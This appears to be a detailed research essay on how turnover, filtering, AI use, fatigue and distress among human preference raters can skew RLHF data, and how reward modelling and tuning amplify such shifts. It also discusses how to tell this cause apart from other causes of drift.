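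An effect of 6.6 points is still large, but how to interpret it depends on whom the filter removes. Other results in the same paper suggest that many ratings are unreliable. One PRISM participant rated an identical exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. On pairs of PluriHarms prompts that made the same request in different words, 16.7 per cent of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. Carelessness could also produce the difference in averages. Someone who moves the slider at random will average about 50, so if attentive raters average 60, careless ones will look 10 points more permissive without holding a permissive view.

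But the formula can also count a steady rater as inconsistent. Suppose two people rate six prompts about privacy, ranging from slightly to extremely intrusive, and six harmless prompts about other things. The first person thinks any intrusion is harmful, so they give all six privacy prompts 90 and the rest 10. The second objects only to the three worst intrusions, and gives those 90 and everything else 10. Both follow a clear rule and could give the same answers again tomorrow. Yet the first person's inconsistency is 0, because their privacy scores are all the same, while the second person's is about 1.5, so a filter would drop the more permissive rater and keep the stricter one.

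This could explain part of the strong negative correlation (−0.65) that Ghafouri and colleagues found between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm rating. They interpret it as a sign that unstable judgments lean towards permissiveness, but it may partly reflect people who judge each request on its details and so tolerate the milder ones. Age, education, politics, income and the other traits measured hardly predicted inconsistency among the 97 people in that analysis, so the filter does not obviously remove a demographic group. It could still remove a point of view shared by people across those groups.

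Giving raters the same prompt twice would be a better test, since a careless rater's scores would vary and a permissive rater's would stay low. The researchers recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items for routine checks. However, the 13-point gap does not come from repeated prompts, and a company that used the researchers' ratio to decide whom to keep might make its pool stricter while believing it had only removed noise.

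### Raters who answer with AI tools

Some raters pass the judgment to a chatbot. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* on 22 September that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their work for using AI to do it. He spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. One said that people used AI "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor said they had taken no joy in the job and had "needed a little boost".

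Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. The projects for OpenAI can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to one of the documents. We can't tell from this what share of them use language models, since "tons" in a group of thousands could mean 1 per cent or 20, and those caught may be a small part of those who do it.

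Even a small share of raters using chatbots could matter, because they can work faster. Suppose 10 raters out of 100 paste each comparison into a chatbot and work three times as fast as the others, for the same number of hours. They supply 30 labels for every 90 from the others, so a tenth of the raters have a quarter of the participation weight. If the chatbot prefers the firm answer to the tenant 80 per cent of the time and the other raters prefer it 50 per cent of the time, the data average will be 57.5 per cent.

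The loss of variety could be worse. If the ten use the same chatbot and it always gives the same verdict on the same item, they are equivalent to a single rater who did all of their work. The effective number of raters in the example would then fall from 80 to about 15. Ordinary quality checks might not reveal this, since people who copy from the same source agree with one another and give consistent answers. On a platform that ranks raters by agreement, they could receive more work.

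Companies look for raters who use AI, and the search itself affects who stays. Cox describes contractors who review other contractors' work for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously quick completion. One document forbids the reviewers to use automatic AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and tells them to judge the overall pattern. They are also told not to explain their suspicions, because raters who know the signs can hide them more easily. Such reviews should reduce the number of AI users, but those who remain will tend to be the ones who edit their text and wait before submitting. Reviewers may also dismiss honest people who write formally or work fast, and no one has published how often this happens. When a task asks only for a click between two answers, reviewers have no prose to inspect and few signs to check besides speed.

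A rater can also stay without trying to judge the answers. A fourth contractor, who has worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. An agreement check risks removing honest dissenters, but it would probably catch this person, because random choices between two answers match other raters only about half the time. It would be much less likely to catch someone who uses a chatbot to do the rating, if the chatbot usually sides with the majority.

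## What does a skewed pool do to the trained model?

In the invented pool with two kinds of rater, uneven retention raised the share of cautious choices from 45 to 52.5 per cent. Developers turn the raters' choices into scores and then push the model towards answers with high scores. The second step can turn a small shift like this, which few users would notice if the model just copied the raters' average, into a large shift in the model's behaviour.

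### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, *r*, and the probability that a rater picks answer 1 over answer 2 is

P = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*)), where *g* = *r*₁ − *r*₂.

Only the gap, *g*, matters. Raters split evenly when the gap is zero, and about 73 per cent of them pick the first answer when it is 1.

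Training searches for the gap that makes the recorded choices most probable. If raters picked the cautious answer in a share *p* of comparisons, the average log-probability of the records is

*p* log P + (1 − *p*) log(1 − P).

The slope of this expression as *g* changes is *p* − P, so it peaks where P equals *p*. Solving for the gap gives

*g* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

which is the log-odds of the pooled choice rate. The reward model does not know who made each choice, so the mix of raters affects it only through *p*. At 45 per cent the gap is about −0.20, in favour of the bolder answer, and at 52.5 per cent it is about +0.10, in favour of the cautious one.

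Neither number describes a typical rater. A reward model trained only on group A would have a gap of +0.41, and one trained only on group B would have a gap of −0.85. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the person implied by such pooled scores a "mythical user". When members of B leave, the mythical user's preferences change even though no real rater's preferences have changed.

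### How tuning magnifies a small shift

The developer next tunes the chat model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. The weight of the penalty is called β. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the standard formula for the best possible result:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(*r* / β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z, which leaves

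new odds = old odds × exp(*g* / β).

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1. Before the pool changed, the odds of the cautious answer were exp(−0.20/0.1), or about 0.14 to 1, so the model gave it 12 per cent of the time. After the change, the odds were exp(0.10/0.1), or about 2.7 to 1, so the model gave it 73 per cent of the time.

If the model starts out equally likely to give either response, the two formulas together put its odds after training at (*p* / (1 − *p*)) raised to the power 1/β. With a β of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, and with a β of 0.1, its odds are the raters' odds raised to the tenth power.

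| β | Cautious answers when raters choose them 45% of the time | When raters choose them 52.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 88% |

A skewed pool still affects the trained model when a developer skips the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that training directly on the annotators' choices aims at the same final model as training with a reward model, but leaves the scores implicit.

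The example assumes that the reward model has seen enough similar comparisons to learn the pooled rate accurately, that tuning continues until it reaches the best result, and that nothing else in training affects caution. Developers often stop earlier or mix in other goals, and either would usually shrink the change. The example also assumes that the raters are closely divided. If the same 7.5-point shift raised the share who prefer the cautious answer from 30 to 37.5 per cent, the model would go from giving that answer 0.02 per cent of the time to 0.6 per cent, a difference nobody would notice.

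Equal starting odds are also unusual. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls them practically impossible for a real language model, and shows that unequal odds pull the tuned model away from what raters prefer. If the model gave the cautious answer 10 per cent of the time before tuning, the change in the pool would raise the tuned model's rate from 1.5 to 23 per cent. If it started at 90 per cent, the tuned rate would rise from 55 to 96 per cent. The same raters can therefore affect two models quite differently.

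### When pooling works like an election

With only two answers, the reward model scores the one chosen more often higher, but with three or more it can score an answer above another that would beat it in a direct vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the choices but that the model never sees, such as the rater's identity. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats each of the others, if every pair is equally likely to be compared.

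Suppose a prompt has a cautious, a balanced and a bold answer. Everyone in group A ranks them in that order. Everyone in group B ranks the balanced answer first, the bold one second and the cautious one last. The table gives each answer's average win rate against the other two.

| Share of choices from group A | Cautious | Balanced | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 20% |
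| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5% |

When group A makes 60 per cent of the choices, the cautious answer beats the balanced one by 60 to 40 in a direct comparison, but the balanced answer still gets the higher score because nobody ranks it last. The cautious answer scores higher only when A's share passes two-thirds, as it does in the mature pool, where A makes up three-quarters of the raters. The majority preference between these two answers changes at 50 per cent, so a developer who relied on it would expect the model's highest-scoring answer to change too early.

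The ranking of answers does not always depend on the mix of raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if raters differ from the average taste at random, and in the same pattern for every answer, preference learning ranks answers by their average value to people. In that case, replacing some raters with others of the same kind would not change the ranking.

Training on comparisons can go wrong when a few people have much more at stake than the rest. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a developer trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the model learns to mention it less. Most users avoid a small annoyance, but a few lose information they need to afford college. A comparison records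 which answer someone preferred but not how much was at stake, and the researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such data, however much of it there is.

The loss would be harder to detect if the low-income students also stopped giving feedback. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, where a wide range indicates that people disagree about the answer. But the width depends on disagreement in the data, so an answer can look uncontroversial once the people who disagree have left.

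Even a balanced pool does not guarantee a model that serves people well on average. Gölz and colleagues study how far the trained model's average benefit can fall below that of the best possible model. If each person supplies only one comparison and chooses between answers fairly decisively, the best model can be about 2.5 times as good as the trained one, whatever the training method and however much data it uses. For standard RLHF, the gap can be far larger when the developer also limits how far the model may move from its starting point. These results describe worst cases rather than typical outcomes, but they mean that restoring the original mix of raters would not by itself ensure that the model's scores fairly summarize what people want.

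### Models trained on different groups' ratings

The clearest experiment on the effect of who rates comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific and showed each of them five answers to prompts about gender, all from a chatbot without safety training. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness (how well the answer recognised the user's feelings).

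Groups of annotators rated answers differently, but by less than the headline figures suggest. According to the paper's summary, men rated answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, but this is a difference in odds. If half of the women called an answer toxic, about 45 per cent of comparable men would. Conservatives had 27 per cent higher odds than liberals of calling an answer emotionally aware, so if half of the liberals did, about 56 per cent of comparable conservatives would.

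The researchers then tuned seven small and medium-sized models separately on different groups' ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group in a pair.

| Groups compared | Quality measured | Difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher with liberal raters |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher with White raters |
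| Female and male raters | Toxicity | 3.5 points lower with female raters |

All three differences were statistically significant, and none came with a detectable difference in the other quality. A different set of raters can therefore change a model even when the prompts, method and amount of data stay the same.

The experiment by Ali and colleagues replaced one group entirely with another, which retention would rarely do. If the effect grows in proportion to a group's share, moving a pool from half to three-quarters liberal would raise the trained model's emotional awareness by about 1.2 points. This is much milder than the jump from 12 to 73 per cent in the invented example, which follows one closely divided choice to its mathematical limit, whereas the experiment averaged over many prompts after a light round of tuning. A small average change could still include large changes on a few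 divisive prompts.

Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. If these participants were easily satisfied, their ratings may have done less to improve the models. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini, the AI model that scored the answers, applied a different standard of emotional awareness from the one these groups used. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85 per cent of the time, but they checked only 50 answers, and two experts can't settle which standard is right.

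How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than the raters' gender. Tuning on everybody's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, and averaging the ratings for each answer reduced it by nearly as much, 22.9 points. Taking a majority vote reduced it by only 15.8. The gap between averaging and voting is about twice the gap between female and male raters.

Majority voting can also magnify a change in the pool before training starts. If five raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, a pool that picks the cautious answer 45 per cent of the time produces cautious labels 41 per cent of the time. A pool that picks it 52.5 per cent of the time produces them 55 per cent of the time. A 7.5-point shift in the raters' choices becomes a 14-point shift in the labels, which tuning then magnifies further.

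### Looking for raters' tastes in released models

Researchers have also tried to identify the people whose views a finished model shares. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues turned Pew Research Center opinion surveys of Americans into OpinionQA, a set of questions for language models. Anyone can then ask a model the questions and see which demographic group's answers are closest. Many similar surveys followed, and according to a review by Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, they consistently find social and political leanings. They also find that models refuse some questions and change their answers when a prompt's wording or format changes.

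A leaning in a finished model could come from its raters, the text it first learned from, the example answers that contractors wrote, or a company policy on political questions. OpinionQA is also poorly suited to identifying a rater pool because it covers only Americans. Many of OpenAI's InstructGPT raters were Southeast Asian, but a comparison with Pew's data could only show which American group most resembled them.

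Elle tests reward models, which are closer to the raters and cannot refuse to respond because they only score answers. She had seven open reward models score every possible answer to each OpinionQA question, then converted the scores into a distribution of opinion. How well the scores matched people's opinions overall depended mostly on the model, but the models tended to match the same groups better or worse, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and did worse for some religious groups and for people with more extreme political views. Specifying which group a model should represent hardly improved the match.

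This agreement is weak evidence of raters' influence. If each developer's raters had influenced its model in their own way, models from different developers should resemble different groups. A shared pattern suggests a shared cause, such as similar text in early training. The method could also produce the agreement. If a reward model scores all the answers about equally, its "opinion" is an even split, which resembles any group that is itself divided. The model will then appear to represent a group split 55 to 45 on a question much better than a group split 90 to 10. That might be why people with strong ideologies appeared poorly represented.

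Elle's tests for stereotypes gave less uniform results. Some reward models favoured stereotyped answers and others did not. That variation is more like what different rater pools would produce, but the models also differed in size and ability. She collected most of her data in the third quarter of 2024. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines five other reward models that score well on RewardBench, the standard test of how well such models pick the better answer, and a wider set of 27. As its title suggests, a high score on that test does not guarantee low social bias.

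Vocabulary is another supposed trace of the rater pool. Chatbots became known for overusing the word "delve", and a popular hypothesis is that this came from raters in African countries where the word is said to be more common in formal English. Tuning could turn a mild preference into a conspicuous habit, so heavy use of a word does not show that raters liked it much. If raters picked an answer containing "delve" over one without it 55 per cent of the time, a model that was equally likely to give either answer before tuning would, with a β of 0.1, give the "delve" answer 88 per cent of the time afterwards.

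To support the hypothesis, researchers would have to show that the habit appeared during preference training, that raters favour the word when two answers are otherwise alike, and that raters from the countries in question favour it more than others do. The word could instead have come from formal prose in the early training text or from contractors' example answers, and later models could have picked it up from text that earlier chatbots wrote. Raters everywhere may also like answers that sound polished. Even if the hypothesis were true, it would show the effect of where a company recruits, not the effect of which raters stay.

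Companies could trace such habits much more easily than outsiders. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture accompanying his textbook, Lambert points out that outsiders can't check whether a trained model reflects what the company asked its raters to reward. They are even less able to check whether it reflects the raters' own tastes.

### What weakens the effect

The mix of raters cannot affect labels that a program assigns. In one method Lambert describes, the developer runs a prompt with and without a condition, such as writing in lowercase letters, and the answer that meets the condition counts as better.

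When the labels come from people, a company can tell them what to prefer. Coyne distinguishes between inviting raters to apply the designers' judgment, with questions such as "Which best fits company policy?", and inviting them to use their own, with questions about what the system should be able to say. Suppose the invented pool is told to prefer the cautious answer, and raters follow that rule in four comparisons out of five and their own taste in the fifth. Group A now picks the cautious answer 92 per cent of the time and group B 86. The change in the pool then raises the average only from 89 to 90.5 per cent. The model is almost always cautious either way, and the skew now comes mainly from the person who wrote the rule rather than from the raters.

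Instructions can matter far more than any group difference that Ali and colleagues found. In Anthropic's early dataset, workers judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for the one trained on harmlessness and 25.1 per cent for the one trained on both. The two parts also contain different kinds of conversation, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference.

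AI feedback dilutes the raters' influence. If an AI judge supplies 80 per cent of the labels in the invented example and splits them evenly, the pooled rate of cautious choices moves only from 49 to 50.5 per cent. With β at 0.1, the tuned model goes from 40 to 55 per cent cautious, compared with 12 to 73 per cent without the AI labels. The judge has its own biases, though, and may have learned some from earlier raters. Ali and colleagues object that written principles such as those in *Constitutional AI* avoid disagreement by fixing values in advance, and so risk imposing a narrow set.

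Raters can also choose only between the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India each picked a favourite from four answers that expressed different values. Their preferences varied widely within every country, but answers sampled from existing models in the ordinary way covered traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average. If neither of two answers reflects traditional values, a traditional rater and a secular one may well make the same choice, and the data will look the same whichever of them stays. The effect of a changing pool could therefore grow if developers showed raters a wider range of answers.

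## How can a changing pool be told apart from other causes of drift?

A shift of a few points in raters' choices can change a tuned model a great deal, so developers will want to know what caused it. The pool of raters may have changed, but the guidelines, the prompts, the model that writes the answers and individual raters' habits may also have changed in the same months.

### Rival causes and their traces

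Each cause should leave a different pattern in the records, provided that the developer kept them.

| Cause | Likely pattern in the records |
|---|---|
| Different people | Continuing raters choose as before, but leavers or newcomers differ from them |
| New guidelines | Most raters change on the day the new version takes effect, mainly on the items it covers |
| New prompts | The average moves with the mix of topics but holds steady within each topic |
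| Better model answers | The average moves when a new model version starts to supply answers, but not on old pairs |
| New interface | Most raters change on the release date, whatever the topic |
| New pay | Raters' speed changes at once, and arrivals and departures change over the following weeks |
| Practice | Each rater changes with the number of items completed, whatever the date |
| Fatigue | Raters change over a session and recover after a break |
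| Distress | Raters change after a run of disturbing items, perhaps for longer than a session |

These causes can also trigger one another. A pay cut may lead raters to hurry and some of them to quit, and a new guideline may drive out the raters who dislike it. If a vendor changes the guidelines and the interface on the same day, even a perfect record of who rated what is not enough to separate the effects of the two changes.

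Improvement in the model's answers is the cause of drift most easily mistaken for a change in raters' taste. Suppose that all raters prefer a moderately cautious answer. At first the model offers them a reckless answer and a moderate one, and they all pick the moderate one, which is the more cautious of the two. After some training it offers a moderate answer and an overcautious one, and they all pick the moderate one again, but it is now the less cautious. The share of cautious choices falls from 100 per cent to zero, although neither the raters nor their preferences have changed.

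Sometimes records show when a change happened but not why. For *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, researchers recruited annotators on Prolific in several rounds. Annotators recruited later passed fewer quality checks and took longer over the training. The researchers could not tell why, and they recruited everyone at once for later studies.

### Splitting a change into two parts

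If a developer can sort raters into groups, simple arithmetic divides a change in the average into a part due to composition and a part due to changes within the groups. Let *s* be a group's share of the labels and *y* the rate at which it picks the cautious answer, with 1 and 2 marking the earlier and later periods. Then

change = Σ (*s*₂ − *s*₁) × (*y*₁ + *y*₂)/2 + Σ (*y*₂ − *y*₁) × (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2,

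where each sum runs over the groups. The first sum is the composition part and the second is the within-group part.

In an invented example, groups A and B each supply half the labels at first, and later A supplies 70 per cent and B 30. A's rate of cautious choices rises from 60 to 62 per cent and B's from 30 to 35. Together, these changes raise the overall rate from 45 to 53.9 per cent, or by 8.9 points. Using each group's average rate across the two periods, the change in composition accounts for 0.2 × 61 − 0.2 × 32.5 = 5.7 points. Using each group's average share, changes within the groups account for the other 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2 points.

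The formula uses average weights because choosing either the old or the new rates would be arbitrary and would change the result. The composition part would be 6.0 points with the old rates and 5.4 with the new ones.

Grouping raters by the wrong trait causes a much larger error. Suppose that A and B go from equal shares to 70 and 30 per cent as before, but nobody changes their mind, so the average rises from 45 to 51 only because the composition changed. The developer does not know who belongs to A or B, and groups raters by legal training, which 80 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B have, as in the earlier weighting example. The share of labels from legally trained raters rises from 50 to 62 per cent, and each category also contains a larger proportion of A than before. The formula attributes only 2.0 of the 6 points to composition and 4.0 to changes within the groups, so the developer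 would wrongly conclude that most of the rise came from changed minds.

The formula also fails if the items are not comparable over time. When a new model makes both answers more cautious, the groups' rates change, and this appears as within-group change even though the raters have not changed. A developer can limit the calculation to items with the same topic and source, but only if the records include both.

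A developer who has an identifier for each rater doesn't need to guess which trait matters. Suppose that half the labels in the first period came from people who then left, and half the labels in the second came from newcomers. The leavers' rate of cautious choices was 40 per cent and the newcomers' is 45, while the stayers' rose from 50 to 52. The average rose from 45 to 48.5. The change among stayers added 2 points, the departures added 5, and the newcomers subtracted 3.5 because they are less cautious than the stayers. The 2 points may still include a change in how the stayers share the work, which the formula can separate if each stayer counts as a group.

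### Practice and fatigue

Studies that keep the same annotators throughout can show how much people change. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues asked 25 people to look for 20 techniques of social influence in invented dialogues. Ten were experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again.

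The average number of techniques per dialogue barely changed, from 2.43 to 2.42, but the experts' average rose from 2.06 to 2.29 while the others' fell from 2.68 to 2.51. These differences are small and may be chance, though the experts also listed clearly more consequences of the influence, 3.27 per dialogue instead of 2.28. An overall average can thus stay stable while two groups change in opposite directions. If the non-experts had left halfway through, their departure would have revealed a change already under way among the experts. Practice may not be the only cause of that change, because the researchers held a session to clear up misunderstandings after the first 30 dialogues.

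*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger change. Three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Nobody joined or left the group, so a changing pool cannot explain the fall.

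The researchers suspect that two of the students had begun to label without much thought, since their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9. But labels in the dataset's overall proportions would form runs of about 1.6 in random order, so a modest change in the tweets could have had the same effect. The students were also supposed to work independently, but timestamps show that all three labelled the same tweet within a minute of one another 901 times, so they may well have been sitting together. Their agreement on those tweets was 98, compared with 65 when more than a day separated their labels. If they conferred, the early agreement was too high, and part of the decline came from the students going back to labelling independently.

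Repeating items without telling the annotator is a more direct check. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stock phrase in research papers, hid 80 repeats among the items. One annotator labelled 61 of them the same way both times, and the second did so for 67. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels also rose from 5.6 to 10.0 per cent between two batches labelled on different days, but was flat within each batch. This jump looks more like a new standard than gradual tiredness. The repeats could not confirm this, because a rise of 4.4 points would change only three or four labels in 80.

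Fatigue can produce yet another pattern. CIFAR-10H, a set of image labels from 2,571 crowdworkers, records the order of each person's 200 answers and the time each answer took. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes one worker who improved over the first images, was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. Such records can reveal this pattern, but the researchers picked this worker for the shape of the curve, so the example doesn't show how common the pattern is.

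### What happens to people who answer many surveys

Survey researchers use the term "panel conditioning" for the effect of repeated participation on people's answers. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) describes a randomised test, the best way to avoid confusing this effect with selection. After a survey about news in November 2019, Pew stopped asking 1,000 of its panel members about the subject and invited 10,855 others to six more surveys on it. In August 2020, 57 per cent of the first group said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 50 per cent of the second.

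Pew thinks the second group had become more honest, since people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news. They could also have been tired of the questions. Either way, their attitudes seem to have changed little, and Pew found no reliable effect on party identification. Similarly, in *Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning*, 981 experienced and 2,809 new respondents differed only on questions that tested knowledge. NORC, an American research organisation, found that time on its panel had no significant effect even on those questions.

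How people answer seems to change more than their opinions do. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues found in *Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study* (2024) that speeding, or answering implausibly fast, was 6 percentage points more common among highly experienced members of a German panel than among those with little experience. Preference raters may change more than any of these panel members, because a rater may repeat one task hundreds of times a week, while Pew's panel members answer about two surveys a month on varied subjects.

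Experienced raters are also the ones who stayed, as in the COVID-19 study of returning workers, so a difference between them and newcomers may reflect who stayed rather than such changes. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, a survey of Austrian voters, has this problem. It had no fresh sample, so it related failed attention checks, speeding through questions and extreme answers to the number of rounds a person had completed.

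*Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (Okubo, 2026) shows how a fresh sample can rule out departures as the whole explanation for drift. Suppose 80 per cent of a cohort remain, and 60 per cent of them choose the cautious answer to some comparison. These people make up 48 per cent of the original cohort. If only 45 per cent of a fresh sample from the same population choose that answer, some stayers must have changed, because the original cohort did not contain enough people who would choose it. If the fresh figure is 50 per cent, departures alone could account for the result.

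This test needs good retention. In the invented cohort described earlier, 44 per cent of raters remain after a year, and 45 per cent of new recruits choose the cautious answer. Even if every remaining rater chose it, they would make up only 44 per cent of the original cohort, less than the 45 per cent who chose it at the start, so the test could never prove that anyone had changed.

The stayers' first answers allow a sharper estimate. In the same cohort, people who stayed for a year were already 6.5 points more cautious when they joined than the cohort as a whole. If they are now 10 points more cautious than a fresh sample, the remaining 3.5 points are the estimated effect of experience. This assumes that the gap would have stayed at 6.5 points without experience.

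Okubo applied five comparisons of this kind to a Japanese panel. Each found differences on between 9 and 29 of the 268 questions suited to all five, but only three questions showed a difference in every comparison. The results for response style were much more consistent. Experienced respondents gave fewer extreme answers, by 0.22 to 0.31 standard deviations, and more answers at the neutral midpoint.

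A similar habit could affect preference data, because raters often mark how much better one answer is than another. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models. If experienced raters avoid strong verdicts, a developer who follows this practice would discard more of their judgments and shift the participation weights towards newcomers.

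### The rater-state hypothesis

Distress is the least studied cause of within-rater change. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained strain start to prefer answers that immediately comfort the user and validate everything they feel. They call a lasting change in a rater's condition a "rater state shift" and, when it alters the recorded choice, a "rater state confound". They do not claim that this has happened to any deployed model. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference rankings.

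In their model, if a fraction *f* of labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of picking the comforting answer by δ, the average chance across all labels rises by *f* × δ. With *f* at 20 per cent and δ at 15 points, the rise is 3 points. By the tuning formula in the previous section, with β at 0.1, a model that would have given the comforting answer half the time would then give it 77 per cent of the time.

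Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts may also change together. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster means they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size. Agreement checks would miss the shift, just as they would miss raters copying from the same chatbot. The 0.1 figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

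Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish two ways distress could enter the data. Raters may carry it over from safety labelling, in which case their choices should depend on their earlier assignments. Or the comparisons themselves may be upsetting, in which case choices should drift within a session as the share of sensitive prompts rises. The distress hypothesis loses support if choices stay stable once an analyst accounts for topic, model version and guidelines.

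The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with total exposure to distressing content. Only a company with records for each rater could test this. Comparing raters with different exposure could be misleading, because those with the most exposure are the ones who did not quit, so the company would have to follow individual raters as their exposure grew.

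The other four predictions concern the models' answers. One is that the comforting style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on factual questions, whereas a developer's general preference for warmth would raise it on all prompts. A planned pilot would test the measuring tools on three successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, using 200 prompts and five answers to each. The pilot has no results yet, and it could not link the style to tired or distressed people because GPT-4o judged the new comparisons used to tune that model.

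### What the public datasets allow

To tell these causes apart, a developer needs five pieces of information: an anonymous identifier that stays with a rater across projects, the date of each judgment, the version of the guidelines in force, the source of each item (including which model wrote the answers), and the reason each rater left. The vendor should record that reason because people who quit in disgust may have held quite different views from people who lost their accounts for low agreement. None of the best-known public datasets contains all five.

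| Dataset | Rater identifiers | Dates | What a reanalysis could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early comparisons) | No | No | Differences between stages of collection, whatever their cause |
| PRISM | Yes | Yes | Differences between people, and early dropout |
| DICES | Yes | No | Differences between people and demographic groups |
| HelpSteer (Nvidia's ratings) | No | No | How much raters disagree about an item |
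| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 release | Yes, for visitors | Yes | Whether frequent and returning voters choose differently |

HH-RLHF is the most frustrating case because developers have used it to train more than 200 models, according to Chehbouni and colleagues. Each comparison contains only a chosen and a rejected conversation, with nothing to identify the worker. The files roughly follow the stages of the project, so a reanalysis could find that choices differ between stages. But workers, prompts and models all changed between stages, and any of them could explain the difference. Chehbouni and colleagues also found no labels that separate trivial harms from grave ones, which makes it harder to account for severity. A companion file of attempts to provoke the model identifies the people who made them and whether they came through Upwork, but it records how successful they thought each attack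 was, not which of two replies they preferred.

PRISM comes closest to a test of selection. Some participants completed its survey of values but never started the conversations, so a researcher could compare their stated values with those of the people who continued. This comparison would cover only dropout at one early point in a one-off study. DICES also identifies its raters, but they judged whether conversations were safe instead of choosing between answers, and the data has no dates, so researchers can't follow the raters over time. Later versions of HelpSteer include several people's scores for an item but don't link one person's scores across items.

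The Chatbot Arena votes let researchers follow repeated choices for the longest time, since the 2023 release covers several months and gives each voter a code. Researchers could compare the first votes of people who returned with those of people who did not. But the voters were unpaid website visitors who wrote their own prompts, and one person may appear under several codes. A difference would show that selection can affect preference votes, but would not show that it does so among paid raters.

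### Why companies withhold the records

There are some good reasons to keep rater records secret. A lasting identifier links thousands of a person's choices, which may concern religion, sex or politics, and removing the name doesn't make such a record anonymous. If only one rater in a pool of 40 speaks Tagalog and works at night, colleagues could easily recognise them. Recording why a rater left may also reveal an illness or a dispute with the employer.

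Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold this information. Competitors would learn from dates and volumes when a new model was in training, and from guidelines what its developer wanted it to do. Vendors treat the size and quality of their workforce as a selling point. Workers who sue them could also use records of sudden removals or heavy exposure to upsetting material.

Neither concern rules out publishing summaries. Okubo could not redistribute the Japanese panel's answers because they are available only under licence, but he released the code, the aggregate results and an artificial dataset for testing the methods. He also recommends that panels publish separate figures for people who joined at different times, since a single average hides the effect of experience. A developer could likewise publish monthly choice rates by joining date, topic and guideline version, leaving out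 any group so small that someone could be identified.

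## What study would show whether retention is shifting the values?

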